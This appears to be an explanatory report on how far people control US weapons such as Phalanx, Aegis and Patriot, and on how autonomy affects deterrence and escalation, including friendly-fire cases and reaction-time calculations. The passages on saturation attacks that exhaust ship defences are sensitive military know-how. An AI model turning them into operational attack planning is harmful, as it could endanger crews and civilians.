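# Human control of US weapons, and how more autonomy would change deterrence and escalation

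## What human control of a weapon means, and why it matters for deterrence

Human control of a weapon is people's ability to choose what it attacks and to stop it. Most American weapons attack only what a person has chosen. The long-standing exception is defence against incoming missiles. *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (Horowitz, 2025) describes the Phalanx, a rapid-fire gun that US warships have carried since 1980, which has an automatic mode for when more threats arrive than a sailor can track. In that mode, the gun selects its targets and shoots at them without waiting for an order.

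That division of labour may not last. On September 30, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, led by a four-star officer, to supply drones and robotic systems to all the armed forces, according to The Straits Times' *Pentagon creates 'Autowarcom' to expand AI and drone capabilities*. The target date for its initial capability is October 1, 2027, according to Vincent's *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (2026), although a command of this kind needs authority from Congress. The White House has also told the Defense Department (which the present administration calls the Department of War) to review and update its policy on autonomous weapons.

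Human control matters for deterrence because an opponent reacts to what it expects American weapons to do. A drone fleet that could sink an invasion force even with its radio links jammed might persuade a government not to invade. But the same fleet might fire on a ship that nobody in Washington meant to attack, during a crisis that both governments were trying to calm.

### One attack, step by step

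Military planners call the sequence of steps in an attack the kill chain. The U.S. Air Force's *Air Force Doctrine Publication 3-60, Targeting* lists the steps as find, fix, track, target, engage and assess, or, in plainer words, detect, track, identify, decide, fire and assess. The list grew out of a 1996 speech by General Ronald Fogleman, then head of the Air Force, who spoke only of finding, tracking and targeting. "Engage" and "assess" came later, as Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Find, Fix, Track, Target, Engage, Assess* (2000) recounts.

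An engagement might begin when a destroyer's radar detects something moving fast and low over the water. The ship's computer combines successive radar returns into a track showing the object's course and speed. Identifying the object is harder. Air Force doctrine divides identification into three levels: whether the object is friendly, hostile or neutral; what type of craft it is; and, when possible, what it intends, which crews may infer from its course relative to friendly forces. A person or a machine must then decide whether the object is a valid target and whether the rules of engagement, the standing orders on when forces may shoot, allow an attack. The ship fires, and its sensors check whether the threat is gone or needs another shot.

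With a **human in the loop**, the system fires only after an officer has chosen or approved the target. If the officer hesitates too long, an incoming missile hits the ship. With a **human on the loop**, the system fires as soon as a tracked object meets conditions the crew set beforehand. The officer watches and can stop it, but if the officer does nothing, the shot goes ahead. With a **human out of the loop**, the system also fires when those conditions are met, but nobody can stop it.

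Machines already detect and track targets in all three arrangements, and few people object. The dispute is over who decides to fire. That decision depends on identifying the target correctly, so an officer who approves a shot at a "hostile missile" that is really a friendly aircraft has had little control, despite being in the loop. Control also depends on how much time the person has. Someone with two seconds to press a halt button has almost no control, even if the system was designed to keep them on the loop.

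### The three official categories

The Defense Department first issued its policy, Directive 3000.09, in 2012. The current version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), uses three categories instead of the loop terms. The Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, matches these categories to the loop terms roughly as follows.

| Loop term | Last point at which a person can change what happens | Official category | Example |
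|---|---|---|---|
| In the loop | Choosing or approving the target | Semi-autonomous weapon system | A homing missile that a pilot fires at a chosen aircraft |
| On the loop | Halting the weapon while it is attacking | Operator-supervised autonomous weapon system | A ship's gun in automatic mode with a sailor watching |
| Out of the loop | Launching it or switching it on | Autonomous weapon system without supervision | A missile that searches for its own target and that nobody can recall |

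The directive defines a weapon as autonomous if, after someone has switched it on, it can choose and attack targets with no more input from a person. That definition covers operator-supervised systems, so a weapon can count as autonomous even when a person is watching it and ready to stop it. To count as supervised, a system must be designed to let that person end an attack "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

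A weapon can count as semi-autonomous even if no one can call it back after launch. The category includes "fire and forget" missiles, which steer themselves after launch and which the pilot may be unable to recall. They qualify because a person selected the individual target, or a "specific target group", before the attack. The directive defines such a group narrowly, as one particular formation of enemy tanks, for example, rather than a model of tank. For missiles that find their target only after launch, the directive relies on tactics. The crew must fire so that the chosen targets are probably the only ones in the seeker's view when it switches on.

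Horowitz imagines a missile that looks, from the outside, much like one fired at specific aircraft that a person picked. A pilot launches it where radio links do not work, and its software searches the sky for an enemy aircraft and attacks the one it finds. Nobody can overrule either missile in flight, but for the searching missile a person picked only a type of aircraft and an area to search.

A weapon can also move between categories, as the Phalanx does when a sailor changes its mode. Orders can also change a weapon's category without any change to the machine. The arms company Anduril markets its Altius drone as having an operator "on the loop", since the drone can carry out a whole mission by itself. But Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul* cites a 2023 interview in which the company's chief executive described operators making the final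 call on each target. Used that way, a drone that could act alone operates as a semi-autonomous weapon. Under the directive, commanders need specific approval before they use a weapon more freely than its existing approval allows. An enemy looking at the drone cannot see which orders apply to it.

### What US policy does and does not require

US policy does not require a person to approve every shot, though many people, including some senior American officers, believe it does. Horowitz, whose Pentagon office rewrote the directive in 2023, says that it intentionally omits any requirement for a human in the loop. The directive requires weapons to allow commanders and operators "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A commander can exercise that judgment before the weapon is near a target. The Congressional Research Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous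 Weapon Systems* (2026) describes a person who assesses the situation and decides to deploy the weapon, which can then operate by itself. Ship and base defences that fire at incoming weapons under supervision are exempt from the extra review by senior officials that other autonomous weapons go through.

Congress has not outlawed such weapons either. A Senate committee approved draft rules on them in 2026, but the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* described their path through the full Congress as uncertain. US forces therefore mostly keep a human in the loop in practice, but Congress does not require it. Nuclear weapons are different, because the government has explicitly committed to keeping a person in the loop.

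It is harder to tell how far US practice has already moved towards autonomy. Just Security interprets the directive to mean that the US military does not currently authorise any fully autonomous offensive weapon, and knows of no reports to the contrary. That interpretation goes further than the text, which permits such weapons after review, but it may still be right about current practice. The Defense Department has neither confirmed nor denied having such weapons.

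Horowitz would drop the "loop" terms altogether because they suggest constant supervision, which even ordinary guided missiles do not receive. He has a point about how officials use the phrase "a human in the loop", which can mean a general who approved the operation or a gunner who approved the shot. The gunner matters a good deal for deterrence and escalation, because the general's approval may be hours old when the weapon fires, and only someone who can still intervene can take account of what has changed since.

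### Scope and mobility

Adding autonomy to a weapon can mean increasing its scope or its mobility. **Scope** is the range of targets, places, times and tasks for which the weapon may act without new human approval. **Mobility** is how far it can travel from the people who launched it and from the place they authorised it for.

A cruise missile carrying the coordinates of one bridge has great mobility and almost no scope. A gun bolted to a ship's deck has no mobility of its own, and its scope is small if it may shoot only at missiles diving towards the ship. If the gun may also fire at boats and helicopters, its scope grows but its mobility stays the same. A drone that patrols a strait for a day and attacks any landing craft it finds has a lot of both. An early example is the Israeli Harpy, in service from the early 1990s, which flew out to find and destroy radar transmitters. It roamed, but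 it attacked only this one type of target, which it could detect by the radio signals the transmitters gave off.

Wider scope mainly makes identification harder. Horowitz's rule of thumb is that autonomous weapons suit "cleaner" battlefields, because he finds it easier to imagine software that reliably recognises warships or bombers than software that judges whether a particular person is a combatant. Greater mobility mostly makes the original decision out of date, because the weapon arrives later and further away, perhaps beyond radio contact, and perhaps over water where an attack has a political meaning it would not have had at the launch point.

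The two are separate, but one can turn into the other. Just Security describes a brigade that launches a drone swarm at a tank formation scouts spotted 20 minutes earlier. By the time the swarm arrives, the tanks have scattered to find cover. If the drones then search the area for single tanks that seem to belong to the old formation, the commander's approval to attack one known group has become permission to search for targets, without anyone deciding that it should, because the tanks moved while the swarm was travelling. Under the directive, a weapon that cannot finish within the time and area its commander intended must break off or obtain new instructions. If its radio is jammed, it can only break off, which defeats much of the purpose of sending an autonomous weapon.

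### Deterrence and escalation

*A Framework for Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems Deterrence* (Sacks 2023) defines deterrence in a standard way, as persuading an opponent that the costs and risks of an action outweigh its benefits. **Deterrence by denial** does this by making an attack unlikely to succeed. For example, a defender might station enough anti-ship drones along a coast that an invasion fleet would probably not reach the beach. **Deterrence by punishment** threatens to retaliate whether or not the attack succeeds, for example by bombing the attacker's naval bases after an invasion.

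Either way, the opponent has to know about the threat and believe it. **Signalling** means communicating the threat through words or actions, and it works only if the other side understands the message as the sender meant it. For example, in 1961 the United States sent an Army brigade to West Berlin. The brigade could not have held the city, but its presence ensured that a Soviet attack would mean fighting Americans.

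Sacks asks whether an autonomous weapon could serve as a tripwire of this kind. He imagines a naval blockade of armed uncrewed vessels, set permanently to attack any foreign craft that comes within a fixed distance. The defender announces the setting, and no frightened or merciful officer remains who might hold fire. The result depends on whether the vessels reliably do what their owner claims and whether the approaching navy has understood the claim:

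- Reliable weapons and a clear signal give a true tripwire, which Sacks considers the most stable case.
- Unreliable weapons and a clear signal amount to a bluff.
- With reliable weapons and a failed signal, the attacker sails on without knowing what awaits it.
- When the weapons are unreliable and the signal has failed too, neither side knows what will happen at the line.

This is a thought experiment, and its best case depends on strong assumptions. Everyone could see the brigade in Berlin, but an attacker cannot see a software setting from another ship's bridge and has only the defender's word for it. The threat is believable because no one will hold fire, but this also means that no one can spare a vessel that crosses the line because its navigation failed.

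**Crisis stability** is a situation in which neither side gains by striking first. It is weak when, for example, two air forces sit on open runways within reach of each other's drones, because whichever attacks first destroys the other on the ground. Sacks expects autonomous weapons to increase the incentive to strike first. Much would depend on the weapons' purpose, since short-range interceptors that protect the runways would reduce that incentive.

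When deterrence fails, or a clash begins by mistake, the problem becomes escalation. Forrest Morgan, Karl Mueller and colleagues at the research organisation RAND defined it in *Dangerous Thresholds* (2008) as an increase in the intensity or scope of a conflict that crosses a threshold which at least one participant considers significant. The threshold depends on that participant's judgement, so the other side may not know where it lies. Analysts at the Dutch institute HCSS distinguish vertical escalation, towards more intense fighting, from horizontal escalation, into new places and domains. A mobile weapon can cause horizontal escalation by going somewhere the fighting has not yet reached.

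Conflicts escalate by three routes:

- **Deliberate escalation** is a choice, as when a navy that has been firing warning shots sinks a ship to show that it is serious.
- **Inadvertent escalation** follows from a deliberate act that crosses a line its author did not know the other side had drawn, as when an air force bombs a radar to clear a path for its aircraft and the enemy had been relying on that radar to warn of nuclear attack.
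- **Accidental escalation** starts with an event nobody intended, such as a missile that malfunctions and hits a neutral tanker.

Autonomous weapons are hard to classify under this scheme. Suppose a drone, working as designed, sinks a ship that falls within its orders but that its commander would have spared. The commander deliberately launched the drone without choosing that ship. The sinking looks inadvertent if the commander meant to authorise attacks on such ships, and more like an accident if the orders were looser than the commander realised. The government that lost the ship cannot inspect the orders or the software, so it may well assume that somebody chose to sink the ship and respond as it would to a deliberate attack.

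The evidence on these dangers is uneven. Warship defences provide the longest record of automatic fire, but their scope is narrow and a crew is close by. Fatal errors by supervised air defences show how supervision fails. The Pentagon's rules set out what commanders may do, while long-range missiles and drone fleets show what happens to control as a weapon travels and searches. Real attacks on uncrewed aircraft and vessels show how governments respond when a machine is lost and no crew dies, but they are only indirect evidence about weapons that choose their own targets. The evidence on Taiwan consists of plans and arguments that no war has yet tested. Wargames let researchers watch people make decisions in a crisis, but the stakes are invented. A mistaken judgment about any of this would do the most harm in the nuclear case.

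## Missile defence on warships: Phalanx and Aegis

Aegis, a combat system of radars and computers, directs a US warship's long-range interceptors. Phalanx is the ship's last defence against missiles that get past them. Crews let Phalanx fire by itself, but a person normally approves each Aegis launch, even though Aegis could run the whole engagement automatically. The difference has less to do with technology than with how far away a mistake could happen and whom it could kill.

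### How Phalanx finds and shoots at a missile

The Navy tested Phalanx at sea in 1977 and ordered production the next year. *Close-in Weapons Systems* (Kunstmann, 2025), a Navy article, describes it as a standalone defence built to respond faster than people can. Its radars, computer and gun share one mounting, so it can find a target without the ship's other sensors.

One radar searches the air around the ship and filters out stationary echoes, which removes much of the clutter from waves and coastline. The computer then assesses whether each moving object is a threat. According to *Close Call in the Red Sea*, a Naval News opinion article, the gun in automatic mode prioritizes objects heading for the ship and ignores those that have already passed it.

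When an object qualifies as a threat, a second radar locks on to it and measures its direction and closing speed. The computer aims at the point where the object and the bullets should meet, and the gun opens fire. It shoots 3,000 or 4,500 rounds a minute, according to General Dynamics' *PHALANX Close In Weapon System* (2024), a manufacturer's brochure.

Phalanx's radar tracks both its bullets and the target, and its computer measures the gap between them and adjusts the aim to close it. A Navy training manual posted online by Integrated Publishing describes this process, called closed-loop spotting, as the gun's main technical achievement. An artillery observer does much the same by watching where shells land and radioing corrections, but a missile arrives too quickly for that. When the radar shows that the target is no longer a threat, Phalanx stops firing and goes back to searching.

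The crew's main decision comes before all this, when it chooses a mode at a control panel. In automatic mode, the computer picks the target and fires. In manual mode, the computer still searches for, tracks and picks out the threat, but it recommends firing and waits for an operator to fire. Manual mode therefore puts a person in the loop only for the last step, and that person depends on the computer's assessment from the earlier steps.

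The crew can also leave the gun in standby, where it does not defend the ship. In 1987, an Iraqi aircraft fired two Exocet missiles at the frigate USS Stark in the Persian Gulf. The U.S. Naval Institute's *Stark Report* recounts that the crew had put Phalanx in standby about a minute before the first missile hit. A lookout saw that missile coming, but nobody passed the report to the officer who needed it.

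A different weakness of automatic mode is that the gun could fire on a friendly aircraft. The Department of Defense's *Phalanx Close-In Weapons System* lists the gun's functions, from search and threat evaluation to kill assessment and ceasing fire, and none of them identifies who owns a detected object. Phalanx reacts to how an object moves, so if a friendly aircraft moves like a threat, only the crew can stop the gun from firing.

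### How much time a crew has

The case for automatic fire rests mostly on how close a missile can get before a ship's radar can detect it. Radar waves travel in nearly straight lines, so the curve of the Earth hides a missile skimming the sea until it is close. For a radar and a missile at heights h₁ and h₂ in metres, the missile comes into view at about 4.12 × (√h₁ + √h₂) kilometres. (Geometry alone would give a factor of 3.57, but the atmosphere bends radar waves slightly downwards, which extends the range.) With the radar at 20 metres and the missile at 5 metres, the distance is about 28 kilometres.

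The time this gives the crew depends on the missile's speed. Tollast (2024), in *US warship intercepts Houthi missile seconds from impact*, gives the speed of one cruise missile used by Yemen's Houthi movement as around 1,100 kilometres an hour, or roughly 300 metres per second. A supersonic missile might fly at 850 metres per second. The table uses an assumed effective range of 1.5 kilometres for the gun, close to the one mile given in the Los Angeles Times' *Shielding U.S. Warships*.

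| | Missile at 300 m/s | Missile at 850 m/s |
|---|---|---|
| Time from the horizon to the ship | about 92 seconds | about 32 seconds |
| Time inside the gun's effective range | 5 seconds | about 2 seconds |
| Time per missile if eight arrive together | about 11 seconds | about 4 seconds |

A real crew would have less time than the table shows. The table assumes the radar detects the missile as soon as it clears the horizon, and it leaves out the time an interceptor needs to reach it.

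Against a fast missile, 15 seconds of human deliberation can leave a ship too little time for a second shot. Suppose an interceptor averages 800 metres per second and the crew takes 20 seconds from detection to launch. The interceptor meets the slower missile about 16 kilometres from the ship, and if it misses, the crew has more than 50 seconds to try again. It meets the faster missile only 5 kilometres out, six seconds from impact. If the crew launches after 5 seconds instead of 20, the interceptor meets the faster missile 11 kilometres out, which leaves 13 seconds for another shot.

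Mounting the radar higher helps only a little. Doubling its height to 40 metres extends the horizon by less than 8 kilometres, which gives about 25 more seconds of warning against the slower missile and 9 against the faster one.

An attacker can leave the crew even less time by firing many missiles together, which navies call a saturation attack. This threat led to Aegis. *Maritime Security Dialogue*, a discussion with Rear Admiral Tom Druggan at CSIS, a Washington research institute, recounts that studies and failed live firings, especially in the 1960s, convinced the Navy that its weapons could not stop a large number of cruise missiles arriving almost at once. With eight of the slower missiles on the way, an officer who judges them one by one has about 11 seconds for each. The officer could approve all eight shots together, but would then be accepting the computer's list of targets without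 judging them.

Phalanx does not solve this problem either, because if the eight missiles arrive together, they all cross the last 1.5 kilometres in the same five seconds, and each gun can shoot at only one at a time. The gun's magazine holds 1,550 rounds, enough for about 21 seconds at the higher rate of fire. Some ships therefore also carry SeaRAM, which uses the Phalanx radar but replaces the gun with a launcher for 11 missiles. DSIAC's *Up Close and Personal* (2018) quotes a warning that opponents can build attacking missiles more cheaply than the United States builds interceptors, so a ship may eventually have to leave the battle to re-arm.

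### Who lets Aegis fire

The Aegis radar can track more than 100 objects at once, according to the U.S. Navy's *AEGIS Weapon System* (2021). The crew controls how the computers respond through if-then rules called "doctrine statements". According to Montgomery (2019) in *Trust in the Machine*, a thesis by a Navy commander, a rule can refer to an object's position, height, course and speed, whether it is in the air or on the water, and whether its transponder gives a friendly reply. Under an invented rule, for example, Aegis would engage any airborne object that is within 20 kilometres, flies below 50 metres, approaches at more than 250 metres per second and gives no friendly reply.

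Crews write these rules before a deployment, using what they know about the weapons they may face, and should revise them when the ship moves to another region. An automatic launch is therefore based on a judgement that somebody made days or weeks earlier about a kind of threat, not about the particular object approaching the ship.

The crew can give Aegis more or less freedom to act on the rules:

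- A keyed Fire Inhibit Switch can disable the missile launchers, so that the ship cannot launch at all until someone turns the key.
- With the launchers enabled and rules that require permission, Aegis tracks and classifies the object, works out how to hit it and then waits for a person to approve the shot.
- With automatic engagement on, Aegis chooses a weapon and launches it as soon as an object meets the rule, while the crew watches and can step in.

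The ship's captain chooses between them. The Federation of American Scientists' *Weapon Posture 1*, a Navy training slide, lists automatic tracking and engagement as allowed "at command discretion". A captain may delegate some of this responsibility to the tactical action officer, who directs the ship's weapons during a watch. But the officers Montgomery interviewed believed that a person should always make the decision to kill, and that this person should be the captain. In 2019 she described human approval as the Navy's standard practice, so Aegis is an in-the-loop system because the Navy chooses to use it that way.

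Her interviews also revealed a practical reason for the choice. Crews do not trust Aegis enough to let it fire by itself, because they do not fully understand how the rules interact and know that radar can make mistakes. In rough weather or near a cluttered coastline, it can show objects that are not there or miss ones that are. The Navy keeps the error rate secret, so outsiders cannot judge whether the distrust is justified.

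Montgomery thinks this caution could get a ship sunk. She imagines the destroyer USS Nitze sailing past a Chinese-held reef in peacetime, with its launchers locked and an officer in the loop. Missiles come in at three times the speed of sound, and the crew has less than five seconds left when it sounds the alarm. The story is fiction written to persuade, but the short warning is plausible, because a missile at that speed covers the 28 kilometres from the horizon in less than half a minute.

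Still, she warns that an accidental shot in those waters could look to China like an attack on its sovereignty. A captain who switches to automatic near the reef is less likely to lose the ship to a surprise attack but more likely to start a fight over a radar error. In peacetime, incoming missiles are unlikely and a mistaken launch could be disastrous, so the captain has good reason to keep a person in the loop. Once a war has begun, missile attacks are much more likely and a mistaken launch can no longer start the war, although it can still kill friendly forces and bystanders.

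### What Phalanx has hit

On January 30, 2024, Houthi forces fired a cruise missile from Yemen towards the Red Sea, and the destroyer USS Gravely shot it down with Phalanx. Four US officials told CNN that the missile came within a mile of the ship (*US warship had close call with Houthi missile in Red Sea*). At 1,100 kilometres an hour, it was about five seconds from impact. US destroyers had previously stopped such missiles eight miles or more away.

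Phalanx had not fired before in that campaign, although US destroyers and aircraft had shot down at least 68 drones and 19 anti-ship missiles since October, according to The War Zone's *Phalanx CIWS Downs Houthi Missile Dangerously Close To Destroyer*. Military Times' *A Houthi missile got within a nautical mile of USS Gravely* (2024) reports that a senior defence official confirmed the gun's use but would not explain why the ship had not used its longer-range missiles.

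The engagement is good evidence that the gun can save a ship when other defences have not, but weaker evidence about autonomy, because officials have not disclosed which mode the gun was in. Naval News suggests the shot was more a necessity than a deliberate choice by the captain. That is plausible with five seconds left, but the crew may have been tracking the missile for over a minute, and an operator in manual mode could have been waiting to fire.

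Phalanx has also hit a friendly ship. On February 25, 1991, during the Gulf War, the battleship USS Missouri launched chaff, clouds of radar-reflecting material that draw missiles away from a ship. The frigate USS Jarrett was two or three miles away with its Phalanx in automatic mode, and the gun fired a burst at the chaff. About four rounds struck the Missouri. One went through a bulkhead and a guest berth, but nobody was hurt.

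Accounts differ on what led to the burst. The Department of Defense's *TAB H -- Friendly-fire Incidents* calls it a malfunction during an attack by an Iraqi Silkworm missile, which the British destroyer HMS Gloucester shot down. The War Zone's more detailed *Battleship Missouri’s Sailors Brace For Incoming Missiles In Intense Desert Storm Video* places the burst in a false alarm later that day, after the Gloucester had left. In this account, Iraqi troops had blown up an oil well, and the crew of another British destroyer mistook the smoke for a launch and warned of a missile. The Missouri's crew responded with chaff, and the Jarrett's gun fired at the chaff, which it could have done without any malfunction.

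The second accident happened on June 4, 1996, during an exercise in the Pacific. A US Navy A-6E attack aircraft was towing a target for the Japanese destroyer Yūgiri to shoot at with its American-made Phalanx. The War Zone's *The Last Time A Japanese Warship Shot Down A U.S. Navy Plane* recounts how the ship locked on to the aircraft instead and shot it down. Both aviators ejected, and the Yūgiri picked them up.

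A Japanese navy official initially suspected a mechanical problem (The Virginian-Pilot, *Japan Accidentally Downs U.S. Fighter*, 1996). The short tow cable may also have made the exercise more dangerous. A Japanese defence official said the cable was only 100 yards long, whereas aircraft typically tow such targets as much as three miles behind them (The Seattle Times, *Japanese Navy Shoots Down U.S. Military Jet By Mistake*, 1996). In October, a Japanese investigation blamed the ship's gunnery officer and captain (The Virginian-Pilot, *Human Error Cited in Downing of Navy Plane by Japanese*, 1996).

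Phalanx cannot distinguish a tow plane from the target it is towing, so the people who allow it to fire have to make sure nothing else is in the way.

Neither accident caused a crisis, because each involved a single navy or allied navies, which could explain straight away what had happened. If the Yūgiri had shot down a Chinese or Russian patrol aircraft instead of the A-6, the mistake would have been far more dangerous, because governments would have had to decide how to respond within hours, and the inquiry took four months to report.

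### Why the Navy accepted automatic fire here

Ship defence suits autonomy partly because there is so little time to react, and partly because very few harmless objects fly straight at a warship, just above the waves, at 300 metres per second. Airliners are nearly as fast, but they cruise about ten kilometres up. A simple rule based on speed, height and direction can therefore separate most threats from most harmless traffic, without software that can identify each object.

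There are also few civilians nearby to hit. *Incorporating Autonomy into Warfighting*, a paper from the non-profit research organisation CNA, recommends that the US military begin exploring autonomous weapons in local defence at sea and under water, where CNA considers the risk to civilians relatively low. The gun's short range limits the harm as well. Its rounds reached the Missouri two or three miles away, but they had lost so much energy that most bounced off.

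The crew is aboard the ship that the gun defends. Sailors know which friendly ships and aircraft are nearby and can switch the gun off when one approaches, but they may die if it is off when a missile arrives. So the people who choose the mode have strong reasons to avoid both firing on friendly forces and failing to stop a missile, which may not be true of someone who launches a drone from hundreds of miles away.

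A sailor has five seconds at most, though, and so has little chance of stopping a mistaken engagement once it has started. The crew mainly controls the system by deciding when to switch it to automatic and when to switch it back.

When the U.S. Navy extended Phalanx to kinds of craft that civilians also use, it put a person back in the loop for those targets. A later version, Block 1B, can also shoot at speedboats, helicopters and small aircraft. A Navy fact file describes a "man-in-the-loop system" for these targets, while the gun still engages missiles automatically. RTX's *Last line of defense* explains that an infrared camera lets operators look at a target before they fire. They have time to do so because a boat at 40 knots takes more than a minute to cross the gun's 1.5-kilometre range.

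Aegis crews face the same time pressure as Phalanx crews, but their interceptors can hit aircraft many miles away, where the crew knows less about what is flying and why. The two best-known mistakes by Aegis ships both involved these missiles. The Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, and the Gettysburg fired at two American jets in 2024 and hit one, as Defense-Aerospace's *How USS Gettysburg Misidentified Friendly F/A-18 Super Hornets and Opened Fire* recounts. The Pentagon's exemption from senior review nevertheless covers both Aegis and Phalanx.

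### Deterrence by a weapon that only defends

A gun that shoots only at incoming missiles deters by denial and poses no threat to anyone who does not attack the ship. An opponent is also unlikely to trigger it by accident, because anyone who launches a missile at a warship knows that this is an attack. By contrast, a lost vessel could stray over the line around the robotic blockade that Sacks imagined.

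A successful defence can also make escalation less likely after an attack. The Gravely's crew was unharmed, so Washington had no deaths to avenge and more freedom in choosing its response. US forces bombed a Houthi drone site soon afterwards, but Central Command, which runs US operations in the region, presented the strike as a response to an imminent threat to ships, not as revenge.

A Phalanx cannot carry out an attack, but the ship it protects sometimes can. The Missouri was shelling the Kuwaiti coast when the Iraqis fired their Silkworms at it, and it carried 32 Tomahawk cruise missiles along with its four Phalanxes. For the Iraqis, any defence that kept the battleship afloat also let it continue shelling. An opponent may therefore reasonably see better ship defences as preparation for an attack.

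These defences also did not stop the Houthis from trying again. On April 3, 2024, they launched a ballistic missile and two drones towards the Gravely, and US forces destroyed all three, according to US Central Command (CENTCOM, 2024). Denial works best on an attacker who cares mainly about hitting the target, but the Houthis could lose a few weapons and still tell their supporters that they had taken on the US Navy. The repeated attempts show only that deterrence was incomplete, because nobody can count the attacks that the defences discouraged.

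A good defence may do more to change how a stronger opponent attacks than to prevent the attack. If a few missiles cannot get through, the obvious response is to fire enough at once to use up the ship's interceptors and overwhelm its guns in the last few seconds. Automatic fire raises the number of missiles this takes, possibly beyond what a smaller navy can fire. But a navy with enough missiles has little reason to fire only one or two, so if a crisis with such an opponent turned violent, the first attack on a US ship might well be large.

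## Fatal mistakes by supervised air defences: Patriot, the Vincennes and the Gettysburg

A sailor watching a Phalanx has about five seconds to stop a mistaken engagement. Crews of longer-range air defences usually have more time, but the extra time has not always prevented mistakes. In 2003, a US Army missile crew in Kuwait had about a minute to decide whether to fire at an approaching object. In 1988, the captain of the cruiser USS Vincennes had three minutes and 40 seconds. Each shot down an aircraft that posed no threat.

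Such an error can begin when software classifies a friendly aircraft as a threat, or when a crew misreads data that the computer has recorded correctly. A software error can also become fatal because somebody approves the shot without really checking the target. These differences matter for any remedy, because a crew that learns to distrust its computer will catch more of the computer's errors but will also overrule it more often when it is right.

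### The British Tornado

Patriot is the US Army's main land-based defence against aircraft and missiles. According to *Patriot Wars* (Hawley, 2017), it has a semi-automatic mode, which keeps an operator in the loop, and an automatic mode, which puts the operator on the loop. The operator can also abort an interceptor in flight.

During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, Patriot crews had to stop Iraqi ballistic missiles. They could also defend themselves against anti-radiation missiles, which home in on a radar's transmissions. In the early hours of March 23, a British Tornado returning from Iraq was beginning its descent to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery's computer classified it as an anti-radiation missile.

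*Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR Mk4A ZG710* (2004), the Ministry of Defence's summary of the RAF's inquiry, reports that a symbol on the Patriot crew's radar display showed an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. The crew sent an identification friend or foe (IFF) signal, which a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer automatically, and received no reply. They fired a missile, which killed the Tornado's pilot and navigator.

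The Patriot crew had followed the rules of engagement. The inquiry found many contributing causes, and Caplin (2004), the minister who announced its findings, told Parliament that no single one was to blame. The computer's criteria for identifying an anti-radiation missile were very broad because they covered the many types available worldwide, not just those Iraq was likely to have. The Tornado's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that triggered no warning in the cockpit. The aircrew did not know they needed to use the procedures for flying home without a working transponder.

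The battery was also isolated. Its communications equipment was still on the way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only by radio through a neighbouring battery. The inquiry lists "autonomous" operation, meaning operation apart from headquarters rather than automatic firing, as a contributing cause. With a fuller picture of the airspace, the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken transponder.

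In the Ministry's account, the crew launched the missile, which suggests that a person made the decision, although the account does not specify the operating mode. That person had very little information that could contradict the computer. The missing transponder reply seemed to confirm the computer's classification, but the computer already counted a missing reply as a sign of a hostile missile, so the crew learned nothing new by checking it again.

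Waiting would have been a better check, since the inquiry concluded that the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. But the Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system, and had not focused on teaching them to spot false alarms. Waiting also seemed dangerous to the crew, because a real anti-radiation missile would have been homing in on their own radar.

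### The US Navy F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders wanted an additional check before Patriot fired again. Hawley recounts that they left the system in automatic mode but had batteries put their launchers on standby, so no launcher could fire until someone made it ready.

Later in the invasion, radar interference produced a track of a ballistic missile that did not exist. The officer directing the battalion's engagements ordered "Bring your launchers to ready", meaning that the batteries should prepare. But they were still in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's onboard seeker searched for the ballistic missile but detected a US Navy F/A-18, and the interceptor steered into the aircraft, killing the pilot.

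Commanders had added a human decision, but at a step that sounded like preparation. The officer either did not know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot it under pressure. The Navy's launcher lock on Aegis ships could lead to the same mistake if a crew left automatic engagement switched on while the launchers were locked, because turning the key would then amount to an order to fire.

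An Army board recommended reprimanding the officer for not aborting the interceptor in flight. Hawley considers this unfair and based on hindsight. He doubts that the launch crew knew for certain that they had engaged an aircraft, since they believed they were shooting at a ballistic missile.

### Why trusting the computer was a mistake in 2003

The Defense Science Board (2005), a panel that advises the Defense Secretary, still judged Patriot's missile defence a substantial success. Patriot engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas it defended, and the board counted eight successes and one probable success. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties over the same 30 days, so friendly flights outnumbered enemy missiles by more than 4,000 to one. The board found that Patriot's "largely automatic" operation, and the trust crews had learned to place in its software,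 suited a heavy missile attack but fitted this war poorly.

The share of alarms that are real depends on how many missiles the enemy fires. Suppose the computer recognises every real missile but also mistakes one friendly flight in 1,000 for a missile. With 41,000 flights and nine missiles, it raises 41 false alarms and nine true ones, so only 18 percent of its alarms are real. If the enemy fires 900 missiles instead, the same computer still raises 41 false alarms, but about 96 percent of its alarms are real. A crew that always trusts the alarm would usually be wrong in the first war but nearly always right in the second.

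The error rate in this example is invented, and the real calculation would be more complicated because about 60 Patriot units could each observe the same aircraft. The board estimated that the units might have made millions of observations of friendly aircraft, enough that even a very rare failure could kill someone. Two of Patriot's 11 engagements hit coalition aircraft.

Friendly pilots came to fear the system too. In a third incident, an American F-16 destroyed a Patriot radar that had locked on to it. Montgomery quotes an unnamed pilot who was glad that nobody was hurt, but also that there was one less radar to target them. If pilots on the same side could react like that, an enemy pilot in a crisis might well attack an automatic defence before it had fired at anyone.

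### Vigilance and automation bias

**Automation bias** is people's tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the Army Research Laboratory who had worked on Patriot since the late 1970s, calls this "automation misuse". He reports that it was a major contributor to both shootdowns.

Hawley traces the trouble to the origins of Patriot's automatic mode. Engineers adapted its logic from Safeguard, a 1970s anti-ballistic missile system that the Army built to fight the opening of a nuclear war at the edge of space. Patriot works lower down, among friendly aircraft. Hawley calls its software "brittle", meaning that it handles unusual or ambiguous situations unreliably. When Patriot entered service in 1984, the Army's guidance was not to use automatic mode at all.

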